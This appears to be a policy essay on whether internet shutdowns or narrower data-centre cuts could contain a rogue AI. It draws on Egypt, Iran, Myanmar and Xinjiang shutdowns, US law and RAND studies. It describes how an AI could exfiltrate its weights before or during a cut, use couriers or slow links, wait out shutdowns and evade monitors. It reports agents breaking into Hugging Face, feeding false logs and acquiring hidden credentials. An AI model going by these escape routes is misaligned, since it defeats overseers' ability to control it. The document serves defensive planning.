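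One terabyte is a realistic size for a large open-weight model. Mistral Large 4, whose weights came out in October, has one trillion parameters (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Two Chinese models, DeepSeek's V4-Pro and Meituan's LongCat-2.0, have 1.6 trillion each, according to Shepparton News. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, but Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists its weights as 4-bit, or half a byte per parameter, which would make 1.4 terabytes. The actual download is a little larger, probably because some parts of the model are stored more precisely. The leading closed models may be larger than these.

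Much smaller models can also be useful to an attacker. One that Air and colleagues tested, Qwen3.6-27B, has 27 billion parameters and ran on a single chip.

| Model | Size | 10 gigabits a second | 20 megabits a second | 56 kilobits a second |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 27 billion parameters, one byte each | 27 GB | 22 seconds | 3 hours | 45 days |
| 1 trillion parameters, one byte each | 1 TB | 13 minutes | 4.6 days | 4.5 years |
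| Kimi K3, as downloaded | 1.56 TB | 21 minutes | 7.2 days | 7.1 years |

These are minimum times, because real connections rarely run at full speed for long.

A fast connection is most useful to an AI system before the shutdown reaches it. Egypt's providers withdrew the routes to about 2,500 blocks of IP addresses in 20 minutes, and a server with a 10-gigabit connection could have sent a terabyte abroad in less time. The transfer would have finished only if the server's own provider stayed online long enough.

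Early signs of a shutdown could give an AI system more time to copy itself abroad. In January 2026, Iran's IPv6 routes disappeared almost five hours before the main cut. In that time, a 10-gigabit connection could have sent 21 copies of a one-terabyte model over IPv4. The AI would have needed hardware ready abroad, and it would have had to recognize the loss of IPv6 routes as a warning, which is much easier in hindsight.

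Sending a model over a slow link that survives the cut would take time. The median national shutdown that IODA recorded between 2018 and 2021 lasted 5.5 hours, long enough for a 20-megabit-per-second link to carry about 50 gigabytes. That is 5% of the one-terabyte model but nearly twice the size of the 27-gigabyte one. The same link could have sent a terabyte during Egypt's five and a half days offline and 19 terabytes during Iran's 88 days. One telephone line would have carried about 53 gigabytes in those 88 days.

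Several slow links can each carry part of a large transfer. At Kashmir's limit of about 250 kilobits a second, one phone would have taken 370 days to send a terabyte, roughly as long as the limit lasted. A hundred phones could have sent it in under four days. Interruptions also do little to prevent a transfer, since file-transfer software can resume where it stopped. Under Myanmar's nightly eight-hour cuts, a transfer that normally takes 4.6 days would have taken about a week.

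A courier can be faster than any of these slow links. Someone who carries a one-terabyte disk on a two-hour train journey moves data at about 1.1 gigabits a second. To run the model, the recipient also needs 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each to hold one terabyte of weights. Few homes with a Starlink dish have such hardware, although almost anyone could store the file and pass it on later.

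### Whether AI systems can copy themselves

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models on simplified versions of the steps needed to copy themselves across the internet. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were better at obtaining money and computers than at installing themselves and keeping access. AISI thought models were unlikely at that time to succeed in real-world conditions.

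Air and colleagues tested the whole process in 2026, on computers they had set up with simple weaknesses and no active defences. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, produced a working copy in 6% of the runs in which it didn't refuse. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, did so in 81%. The Claude models installed an open model's weights because they had no access to their own. Qwen3.6-27B, which was copying its own weights, succeeded in 33% of the runs in which it didn't refuse.

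In a separate test, Qwen3.6-27B started on a computer in Canada, and successive copies reached machines in the United States, Finland and India with no human intervention after the first instruction. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, slightly longer than Iran's main cut in January.

The researchers told the models to make the copies, so these results are better evidence of what models can do than of what they would choose to do. Real targets are also often better defended than those in the tests. But models have improved quickly since AISI's 2025 tests, so its judgement about real-world conditions is no longer safe to rely on.

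METR's *Progress Report* (2026) covers a different situation, AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that these agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken extreme actions to gain long-term power. When it published the report in June, it expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

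### The case that the precedent carries over

Governments have cut connections quickly enough to interrupt much of what a rogue AI might try. The main cut took 20 minutes in Egypt and roughly two to five hours in Iran's two shutdowns of 2026. In the weeks after Iran's February cut, about 99% of the Iranian hosts previously visible from abroad disappeared. Host counts don't measure capacity, but traffic had also fallen to almost nothing. An AI system in Tehran that used rented computers in other countries would probably have lost access to all of them by the first afternoon.

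The people who got back online usually needed equipment, money and help, as with the smuggled satellite terminals in Iran, or had to travel, as in Kashmir. An AI system can't pick up equipment or travel, so it would need people to do these things, and it would have to recruit them before the cut or over a connection that survived it. A government's threat of prison has no obvious effect on an AI system, but it could well deter someone from plugging in a terminal for one.

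The best counterexample is Myanmar's scam compounds, which got back online after Thailand's cuts and again when Starlink became unreliable. They had large revenues, armed allies and staff who could lay cable through a war zone. A rogue AI might be able to pay for similar help, but would need time to find it.

A protester may need only a text message naming a meeting place, but a copy of a large model needs a big file and scarce chips. Disconnection could therefore stop an AI from spreading even if it left a good deal of messaging possible. Cutting off a system that directs distant machines would also interrupt its control over them. The infected computers in Egypt in 2011 seem to have missed an order sent during the shutdown.

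Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, think that shutting down an AI confined to data centres is technically fairly straightforward, but that it would be much harder, and perhaps impossible, once the AI had spread widely to personal computers. A quick internet shutdown might keep the AI in those data centres while engineers found its servers and turned off the power. To do this, the shutdown would only have to last hours or days, and it could leave some messaging links open as long as none was fast enough to carry the AI's weights out in that time.

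### The case that it doesn't

A government can contain an AI by shutting down the internet only if no copies of the AI's weights exist outside the disconnected area, which won't be true of a popular open-weight model. When Willison wrote about the release of Kimi K3's weights, seven companies were already offering the model through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. If one copy went rogue, a shutdown in one country could still cut off that copy, but it couldn't stop someone elsewhere from running the same model with the same instructions.

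A closed model could also escape before anyone asked for a shutdown. Axios reports that when OpenAI's monitoring raises an alarm about an agent, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In that time, a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can carry 2.25 terabytes, which is more than the size of Kimi K3. The company may well have other controls that would prevent such a transfer. But monitors can also miss an attack. Axios reports that 20 of 40 specially designed simulated attacks went undetected by Anthropic's monitors in all ten trials. A government would normally learn of the problem after the company did, and would then need time to decide and issue orders.

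Exemptions are a further weakness, because governments tend to preserve the connections an AI system would use. Myanmar's army left fixed business lines on during the day, and Iran prepared to register 91,000 holders of commercial cards. An AI on an approved company's server would need no satellite dish or helper to stay online. Some of the Iranian hosts that stayed visible had never depended on the national gateways. Software may also tolerate bad connections better than people do. The growing share of automated traffic from Iran in early January is consistent with this, but it is weak evidence.

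The comparison with protesters also fails because disconnected copies of an AI might become several complete organisations, each with the same knowledge and plans, while people in a disconnected city don't. In Air and colleagues' longest test, each new copy received the original instructions and could continue without contacting the others. A copy stuck inside a country could still attack anything it could reach over the domestic network, much as a self-guided drone can reach its target without a link.

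An AI system can also wait out a shutdown. People lose income and contact with relatives every day, and the pressure on the government to reconnect them usually grows. A model stored on a disk has no such losses and doesn't need electricity. A rogue AI could resume contact with its other copies as soon as service returned, as Egypt's infected computers apparently did with their controller. The government would therefore have to find and remove every copy in the disconnected area before restoring service.

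Eradicating a rogue AI would be hard without the internet. Vermeer (2025) concludes in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND study, that even a worldwide shutdown could only contain a rogue AI. People would have to eradicate it by other means and coordinate that work offline. Barnett and colleagues suggest tracing a rogue AI through its internet addresses to find the hardware it runs on, but a shutdown would stop much of the traffic that investigators could use for this. They could trace the copies before requesting the shutdown, but the delay would give the AI more time to make new ones.

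## Whether the United States, or many states together, could cut the internet

Most of the hardware that runs frontier AI is in the United States and China. Egypt, Myanmar and Iran, where the best-measured shutdowns happened, have very little of it, so a dangerous AI system is unlikely to be running there. Neither the American nor the Chinese government has ever disconnected its whole country. China's government owns the companies that carry nearly all traffic across its border, whereas the American government would have to give orders to a very large number of private networks, under laws never used for this purpose.

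### How many companies connect a country to the world

When Syria went offline in November 2012, Renesys, the company that had tracked Egypt's shutdown, published a ranking called *Could It Happen in Your Country?* The ranking was based on the number of companies in each country with direct connections to foreign providers. A government can easily order two such companies to disconnect, but it will have trouble getting forty to obey.

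| Companies at the border | Countries | Risk of disconnection | Examples |
|---|---:|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 61 | Severe | Syria, Libya, Myanmar |
| 3 to 9 | 72 | Significant | Egypt, Iran, Pakistan |
| 10 to 40 | 58 | Low | India, Israel, China |
| More than 40 | 32 | Very low | United States, Canada, Netherlands |

Renesys thought a determined government could disconnect a country in the third group, but that doing so would take days or weeks and keeping it offline would be even harder. Myanmar's later history fits the ranking. By 2021 it had many more providers, and the army took two weeks to get most of them offline at the same time.

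The ranking leaves out who owns the companies, so China looks safer in it than it should. Three state-owned carriers, China Telecom, China Unicom and China Mobile, handle nearly all of China's foreign traffic. Bischof and colleagues found that national shutdowns are more common where the state owns more of the network, which suggests that ownership matters as well as the number of companies.

The United States has many networks, and its government owns few of them. In October 2026 an automated report on the routing mailing list of RIPE, a forum for network operators, counted 19,533 networks (autonomous systems) announcing addresses in the United States, Canada and parts of the Caribbean. Egypt had about fifty in 2011. Only 1,930 of the 19,533 carry traffic for other networks, and a government that controlled the networks the rest connect through could ignore the rest.

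These numbers somewhat overstate the difficulty, because the internet is becoming more concentrated. APNIC's *BGP in 2025* (2026) finds that the average route passes through fewer networks than it used to, and describes a trend towards "increasing centrality". Cloud companies also hold a good deal of the address space. Amazon's main network announced about 5% of all IPv4 addresses in the routing tables at the end of 2025. A government that wanted to disconnect an AI system running on rented cloud computers could therefore reach a huge number of servers through one company, but cutting that company off would also take its other customers offline.

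Egypt's internet remains much more centralised than that of the United States, where no single building is as important as the Ramses exchange in Cairo. The exchange was at the centre of the 2011 shutdown. APNIC recounts that a fire there in July 2025 killed four people, disrupted internet and telephone service and stopped trading on the stock exchange.

### China and the Xinjiang shutdown

China's longest known shutdown began after riots on 5 July 2009 in Ürümqi, the capital of Xinjiang, a north-western region with about 22 million people. The authorities put the death toll at 197. Within hours they cut the region's internet, text messages and international calls. Full internet access returned on 14 May 2010, after 312 days, about 100 days longer than Kashmir's later shutdown.

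Xinjiang's residents could still open some local websites, including those of banks and the regional government. In late December the authorities allowed two state news sites, and over the following weeks added parts of the big commercial portals. This was an early version of the allowlists that India and Iran later used. As in Kashmir, some people took long train journeys to get online, in this case to the neighbouring province of Gansu.

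The Xinjiang shutdown shows that China's government can isolate a large region for ten months without having to threaten any operators. But Xinjiang produced only a little over 1% of China's output in 2009, so the government could bear the economic cost fairly easily. Disconnecting Beijing or Guangdong for that long would cost far more.

An outage on 20 August 2025 also gives some evidence of what China could do at its national border. Filtering equipment broke all connections between China and the rest of the world on port 443, which most encrypted web traffic uses. GFW Report, a group that monitors Chinese censorship, measured the disruption at 74 minutes. Nobody outside the government knows whether it was a test, a mistake or something else. Ordinary web pages failed to load, but other common ports kept working, so software using them could still get through.

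China could therefore probably filter traffic at its border as Iran did in 2026, but an AI system in a Chinese data centre could still use the domestic network.

### What American law allows

The president's main power over communications networks comes from section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, which Congress wrote for radio, telegraphs and telephones. The president can close radio stations, a category that would cover mobile masts, after proclaiming a war, a threat of war, a public disaster or another national emergency, but can close facilities for wire communication only after proclaiming a state or threat of war involving the United States. The power over wires, which Congress added in 1942, ends no later than six months after the war or threat does.

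These powers are poorly suited to stopping a rogue AI, because the wider set of emergencies applies to phones, while data centres depend on fibre, which counts as wire. Government lawyers might argue that an AI attacking power stations amounts to a threat of war, particularly if they suspected a foreign state of running it. No president has used section 706 to shut down the internet, so no court has ruled on that argument. The law doesn't require the president to ask Congress or a judge first, so a shutdown could begin before anyone challenged it.

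The United States has a separate procedure for shutting down mobile networks. After the London bombings of July 2005, officials in New York shut off mobile service in four road tunnels without much coordination. The following year the federal government adopted Standard Operating Procedure 303. Under this procedure, a state's homeland security adviser or the Department of Homeland Security sends a request to a national coordinating centre, which asks a series of questions to check that the shutdown is necessary. If satisfied, the centre confirms to the mobile companies that the order is genuine, and they shut down service in the affected area, which can be as small as a tunnel or as large as a metropolitan area. The same centre handles the order to restore service.

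This is the closest American equivalent to India's standing arrangements with its operators. Its speed is hard to judge, because an appeals court ruled in 2015 that the department could keep most of the text secret. Like India's mobile shutdowns, it would leave a data centre's fibre working.

An owner of network equipment may not need a government order to turn it off. BART, the San Francisco area's transit agency, controlled the equipment that provided mobile service in its underground stations. In August 2011 it switched off that service for about three hours to disrupt a planned protest.

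Congress considered a broader power in 2010. That June, Senators Joe Lieberman, Susan Collins and Tom Carper introduced the Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act. Their bill would have let the president declare a cyber emergency for thirty days at a time, and let a new federal centre order companies that ran critical infrastructure to take emergency measures. Critics called this an internet "kill switch". The sponsors replied that section 706 already gave the president a cruder power, which their bill would replace with a more limited one. A Senate committee approved the bill, but the full Senate never voted on it. In February 2011, just after Egypt's shutdown, the senators introduced a version that expressly denied any official the authority to shut down the internet, but it also failed.

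The kill switch bills of 2026 target AI developers instead. In July, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to do so in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). In late November, Lieu, by then the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, wanted Congress to grant such powers before its session ended, Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports.

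Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objects that lawmakers haven't made clear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off, or when that would be justified. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, think the proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out that decision. They describe the existing legal authorities for forcing a network disconnection as ill-suited, untested, or both.

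Colgan and colleagues acknowledge that officials might quickly disregard such legal obstacles in an extreme emergency. The law matters more in a case like the one they describe, in which an AI agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and extracts payments from them. That is serious enough to justify disconnecting the agent, but perhaps not for a telecom company to obey an order its lawyers think is illegal.

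### Three ways to shut down the whole internet

Disconnecting the United States would leave any foreign copies of an AI in contact with each other. In his November 2025 paper for RAND, Vermeer considered whether the American government could shut down the internet worldwide, alone and at short notice. He assumed that a rogue AI had spread around the world, or was about to, and threatened a catastrophe. In Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026), he complained about drastic proposals for such a case, saying that "people throw out these wild options as viable possibilities".

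A few very large backbone networks, called Tier 1 providers, can reach the whole internet through agreements to exchange traffic with each other for free. If they all withdrew their routes at nearly the same time, as Egypt's providers did on a smaller scale, most of the internet would become unreachable. They could prolong the outage by refusing new routes and ignoring their neighbours' withdrawals.

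Vermeer thinks this would work only if the American government controlled nearly all the Tier 1 providers at once, those providers could stop routing quickly, and the AI could not set up fast routes of its own through smaller networks. The first condition is doubtful because most Tier 1 providers are probably based abroad, and there is no published list of them. He is most sceptical of the last, since a capable AI might build new routes through systems it had taken over. Other networks' monitoring systems might also detect the sudden change and automatically reverse it or filter it out.

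He may slightly overestimate the AI. It could change the settings of a router it controlled, but it could use only existing cables, and many small networks have little spare capacity. His point about control is stronger. Egypt's government could threaten the companies whose cooperation it needed, while the American government does not have that power over a carrier based in Sweden or Japan.

Vermeer also says that making every network unreachable would require withdrawals by about 200,000 autonomous systems. That number is far too high. RIPE's mailing list gives 79,532 in the IPv4 routing table on 17 October 2026, and APNIC counted 77,900 that January. The mistake doesn't affect his argument, because getting 80,000 organisations to act together is hardly more realistic.

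He also considers a more technical version involving BGPSec, a security system that uses cryptographic certificates to check routing announcements. Someone who controlled the authorities that issue the certificates could cancel the big networks' certificates, and other networks would then reject their routes. But this would affect only networks that use BGPSec, and few do. In a 2022 survey of operators who had joined a routing security programme, only 15% had reviewed or tested an early version.

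**Disabling the root name servers.** The domain name system translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses. Officials could shut down the 13 root servers at the top of this system or make them give false answers. Twelve organisations run the servers, which have nearly 2,000 copies around the world. Nine of the organisations have their headquarters in the United States, and the other three are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Vermeer therefore thinks disabling the servers may be the more practical option for the American government.

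The effect would be slow, however, because providers keep recent answers in local caches and many administrators keep their own copies of the root file. Vermeer expects most lookups to fail only after about a day, which is longer than the median national shutdown lasts.

The deeper problem is that software can store the numerical addresses it needs and connect to them directly. The name system exists for people, who can't remember strings of numbers. Vermeer's plan works only if the AI depends on names and the local copies prove inadequate, and he finds the first assumption particularly hard to believe. Iran's government used false answers to name lookups in June 2025, but only alongside other kinds of filtering. Disabling the root servers would probably harm hospitals and shops more than the AI.

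**Disconnecting exchange points and cables.** A physical shutdown would cut connections at internet exchange points, the buildings where networks pass traffic to each other, and where submarine cables come ashore. Vermeer cites counts of 1,000 to 1,500 active exchange points and more than 600 active or planned cables. A few of these sites matter far more than the rest, and he names exchanges in São Paulo, Frankfurt, Amsterdam, London and Ashburn, Virginia. He thinks disabling the top 10 to 20 exchanges and some important groups of cables could disrupt most internet traffic.

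Disconnecting all the internet exchanges would need thousands of people at hundreds of sites and nearly unanimous international agreement. Explosives or power cuts would be quicker at each site, but there are too many sites to destroy without other countries' help. Even then, satellites would still work, as would the private links between large companies' networks, some of which run over the companies' own submarine cables. Vermeer concludes that total physical disconnection could not be done quickly enough to be useful.

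A partial shutdown might still help. Submarine cables carry more than 99% of traffic between continents, so without them an AI would have to send its weights from one continent to another over much slower links, though its copies could still exchange messages. Vermeer recognises that the strategy would seriously impede a rogue AI, but doubts it could be carried out.

A shutdown would contain the AI but not remove it, so Vermeer also considers two tools that might remove it. One is a nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere, whose electromagnetic pulse can damage electronics. He estimates that it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover an area the size of the contiguous United States with a strong pulse. Ordinary buildings might still protect much of the equipment inside, and other nuclear powers could mistake the attack for the start of a war.

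The other tool is a specialised AI that would move from computer to computer, finding and deleting the rogue AI. Nobody has built one, and making it powerful enough to succeed might mean giving it the independence that made the rogue AI dangerous. It would also need a network to travel over. Vermeer suggests releasing it before shutting down the internet, but this would give the rogue AI more time to spread.

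### If many governments acted together

Governments acting together could each shut down their own networks with methods that governments have already tried, and they would not need control of the Tier 1 providers. A worldwide shutdown would consist of these national ones. The main cuts in Egypt and Iran took between 20 minutes and about five hours once they began. If governments agreed on a plan beforehand, a large part of the world might go offline within a day.

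The countries that are easiest to disconnect have the least AI hardware. The 61 countries that Renesys rated at highest risk of disconnection could probably all go offline without disconnecting any major AI data centre. The United States would be the most important member of a coalition to cut the internet, and it is one of the hardest countries to disconnect.

A small country with few chips could refuse to disconnect without weakening the plan much. If a country with large data centres refused, any copies of the AI there could keep working and communicating with each other, although they would lose contact with the countries that had disconnected. Satellite companies would also have to take part, as Iran's experience with Starlink shows.

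Governments would also want proof that others had gone offline, especially if they suspected a rival of planning to gain from the shutdown. Measurement projects such as IODA could supply some of that proof if they used probe and traffic data as well as routing data. But they collect this data over the internet, which would become harder as more countries disconnected.

Vermeer excluded this kind of cooperation because he was studying what one country could do quickly. He concludes that governments should plan before a crisis, because starting negotiations during one would take too long.

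### What participants chose in RAND's exercises

RAND also ran four two-hour exercises, beginning in spring 2025, in which 50 people played senior members of the National Security Council advising the president (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). Seventeen of the participants were current or former government officials, and most of the others were analysts.

In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, investigators find that uncontrolled AI agents carried it out. By then, the agents have spread around the world and begun taking over factories.

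Participants' choices in the first round depended heavily on whom they blamed. They considered an attack by China an act of war and wanted to prepare for a confrontation near Taiwan, but if a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work quickly with China to lock down networks. Doing both would be very difficult, so they looked for steps that made sense whoever the attacker was, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

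Participants in all four exercises doubted that the United States could carry out a wide-scale shutdown of cyber-physical systems, such as robots and computer-controlled water plants. They wanted to know which systems were the most dangerous, which infrastructure to unplug first, and how unplugging it would harm the public. They also wanted arrangements with the companies that make and run the equipment. Some suggested building physical shutdown switches into machines in case an attacker took over the software.

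All four groups wanted to strike back once they knew the attacker was an AI, but they weren't sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. All four also wanted a back channel to China, set up in advance. One group pointed out that the AI might have compromised the telephone and internet systems officials would need to coordinate, so the government should have a separate, trusted way to communicate. Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by this stage.

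These exercises are good evidence of what experienced people would worry about, but much weaker evidence of what would work. RAND wrote a scenario in which the AI had already spread everywhere, so it isn't surprising that participants thought they were too late. Vermeer co-wrote the report, so its doubts about broad shutdowns are not fully independent of those in his own paper. Still, the participants' preference for isolating particular data centres is notable, because Vermeer had deliberately left such measures out of his study.

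### The case for narrower cuts

Disconnecting one building is a far smaller task than disconnecting a country. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) notes that a network cut can be as narrow as blocking one address or broad enough to separate many networks. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji advise officials to find the source of the incident, choose the least disruptive measure that would stop it, and identify who controls that measure and how to reach them. Officials also need a way to check that the measure worked.

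In the simplest case, the data centre's operator disconnects its own equipment, without help from any outside network. If the operator is unwilling, out of reach or compromised by the AI, the government would have to turn to the companies that connect the building to the outside world. Colgan and colleagues list transit providers, internet exchanges and the owners of shared data centres, and note that a single missed path could defeat the effort. Egypt's shutdown illustrates the risk, since the authorities took four days to disconnect Noor. But far fewer carriers serve one building than a whole country, and somebody could list them beforehand.

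Preparing in advance could remove much of the delay. For each large AI data centre, a government could keep a record of every fibre connection, including private links to the same company's other sites. It could agree with each carrier on a named contact, as India's rules require, and on how to confirm that an order is genuine, and then practise the procedure. Vermeer considers disconnecting the exchange points infeasible today, but accepts that rebuilding some of the infrastructure to allow prompt disconnection could change this.

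Disconnecting a data centre's fibre at the building might also take effect sooner than cutting its electricity, because a backup generator can't replace the fibre. Colgan and colleagues found that American officials could not legally cut a data centre's power fast enough, and that in two recent events, backup supplies kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. But the AI would keep running inside the building, so somebody would still have to switch off the machines.

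All this assumes that officials know where the AI is. Running a model takes much less computing power than training it, so a rogue AI could run in places that are smaller, more numerous and harder to spot than those where a developer could have trained it. In Colgan and colleagues' scenario, the agent also feeds false logs to the company that deployed it. They think cutting it off is unlikely to work if it can move to new computers faster than officials can detect it and issue orders. Narrow cuts are therefore most useful early, and against models too large to run on ordinary hardware.

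A system for disconnecting data centres could itself become a weakness. An attacker who gained control of it could shut down hospitals' and banks' computers, and a rogue AI might try to disable it before doing anything else. Manual switches and orders confirmed by telephone would be harder to attack but slower to use. Participants in two of RAND's exercises raised concerns about security and civil rights when they discussed putting shutdown switches in many networked products. Russia's internet cuts against drones soon became useful for other purposes, which gives good reason for such concerns.

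### Emergency plans and company switches

Barnett and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to be able to halt dangerous AI development, have proposed a plan called "Last-minute Wake-up" for leaders who act only after AI has caused substantial harm. Governments would first shut systems down to deal with the immediate emergency, then monitor AI chips worldwide to stop anyone from training more capable models. Depending on how well the monitoring worked, they might switch chips off entirely or allow approved uses.

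Much of the plan depends on knowing where the AI chips are. Barnett and colleagues would have manufacturers and distributors report shipments, and would gather the chips into a few declared data centres that inspectors could visit. They consider shipment tracking, inspections and data-centre controls, such as kill switches for chips and limits on the links between them, technically ready. Moving the chips into declared data centres would take significant effort. In their assessment, chips that can report their own location don't yet exist even as working prototypes.

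The same measures would make a narrow disconnection much easier. A government with a complete register of large data centres would know which buildings to isolate and could skip most of the search. But the register would have to exist before the emergency, and it would not cover smaller computers, which are enough for smaller models. Barnett and colleagues hope to leave consumer computers out of the monitoring but accept that this may not be possible if capable models have already spread.

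Companies have been building their own shutdown mechanisms, mostly for individual agents. OpenAI changed its response system after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Axios reports that OpenAI is working towards "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", which would remove the wait for a human decision. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That would have been ample time to disconnect the agents, but OpenAI's claim is about an attack whose details it already knew.

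Anthropic has put more effort into testing whether AI monitors notice sabotage than into automatic shutdown. MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, sells Agent Kill Switch, which lets an operator stop one request, one session, one agent or, in an emergency, everything in a company's account. It blocks the credentials, such as passwords and access tokens, that an agent needs to use other systems.

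This is much more precise than any internet shutdown, since everyone else stays online. But Colgan and colleagues expect this kind of measure to fail if an agent has obtained credentials that no human knows about, and they say AI agents have already acquired and used credentials unknown to their operators.
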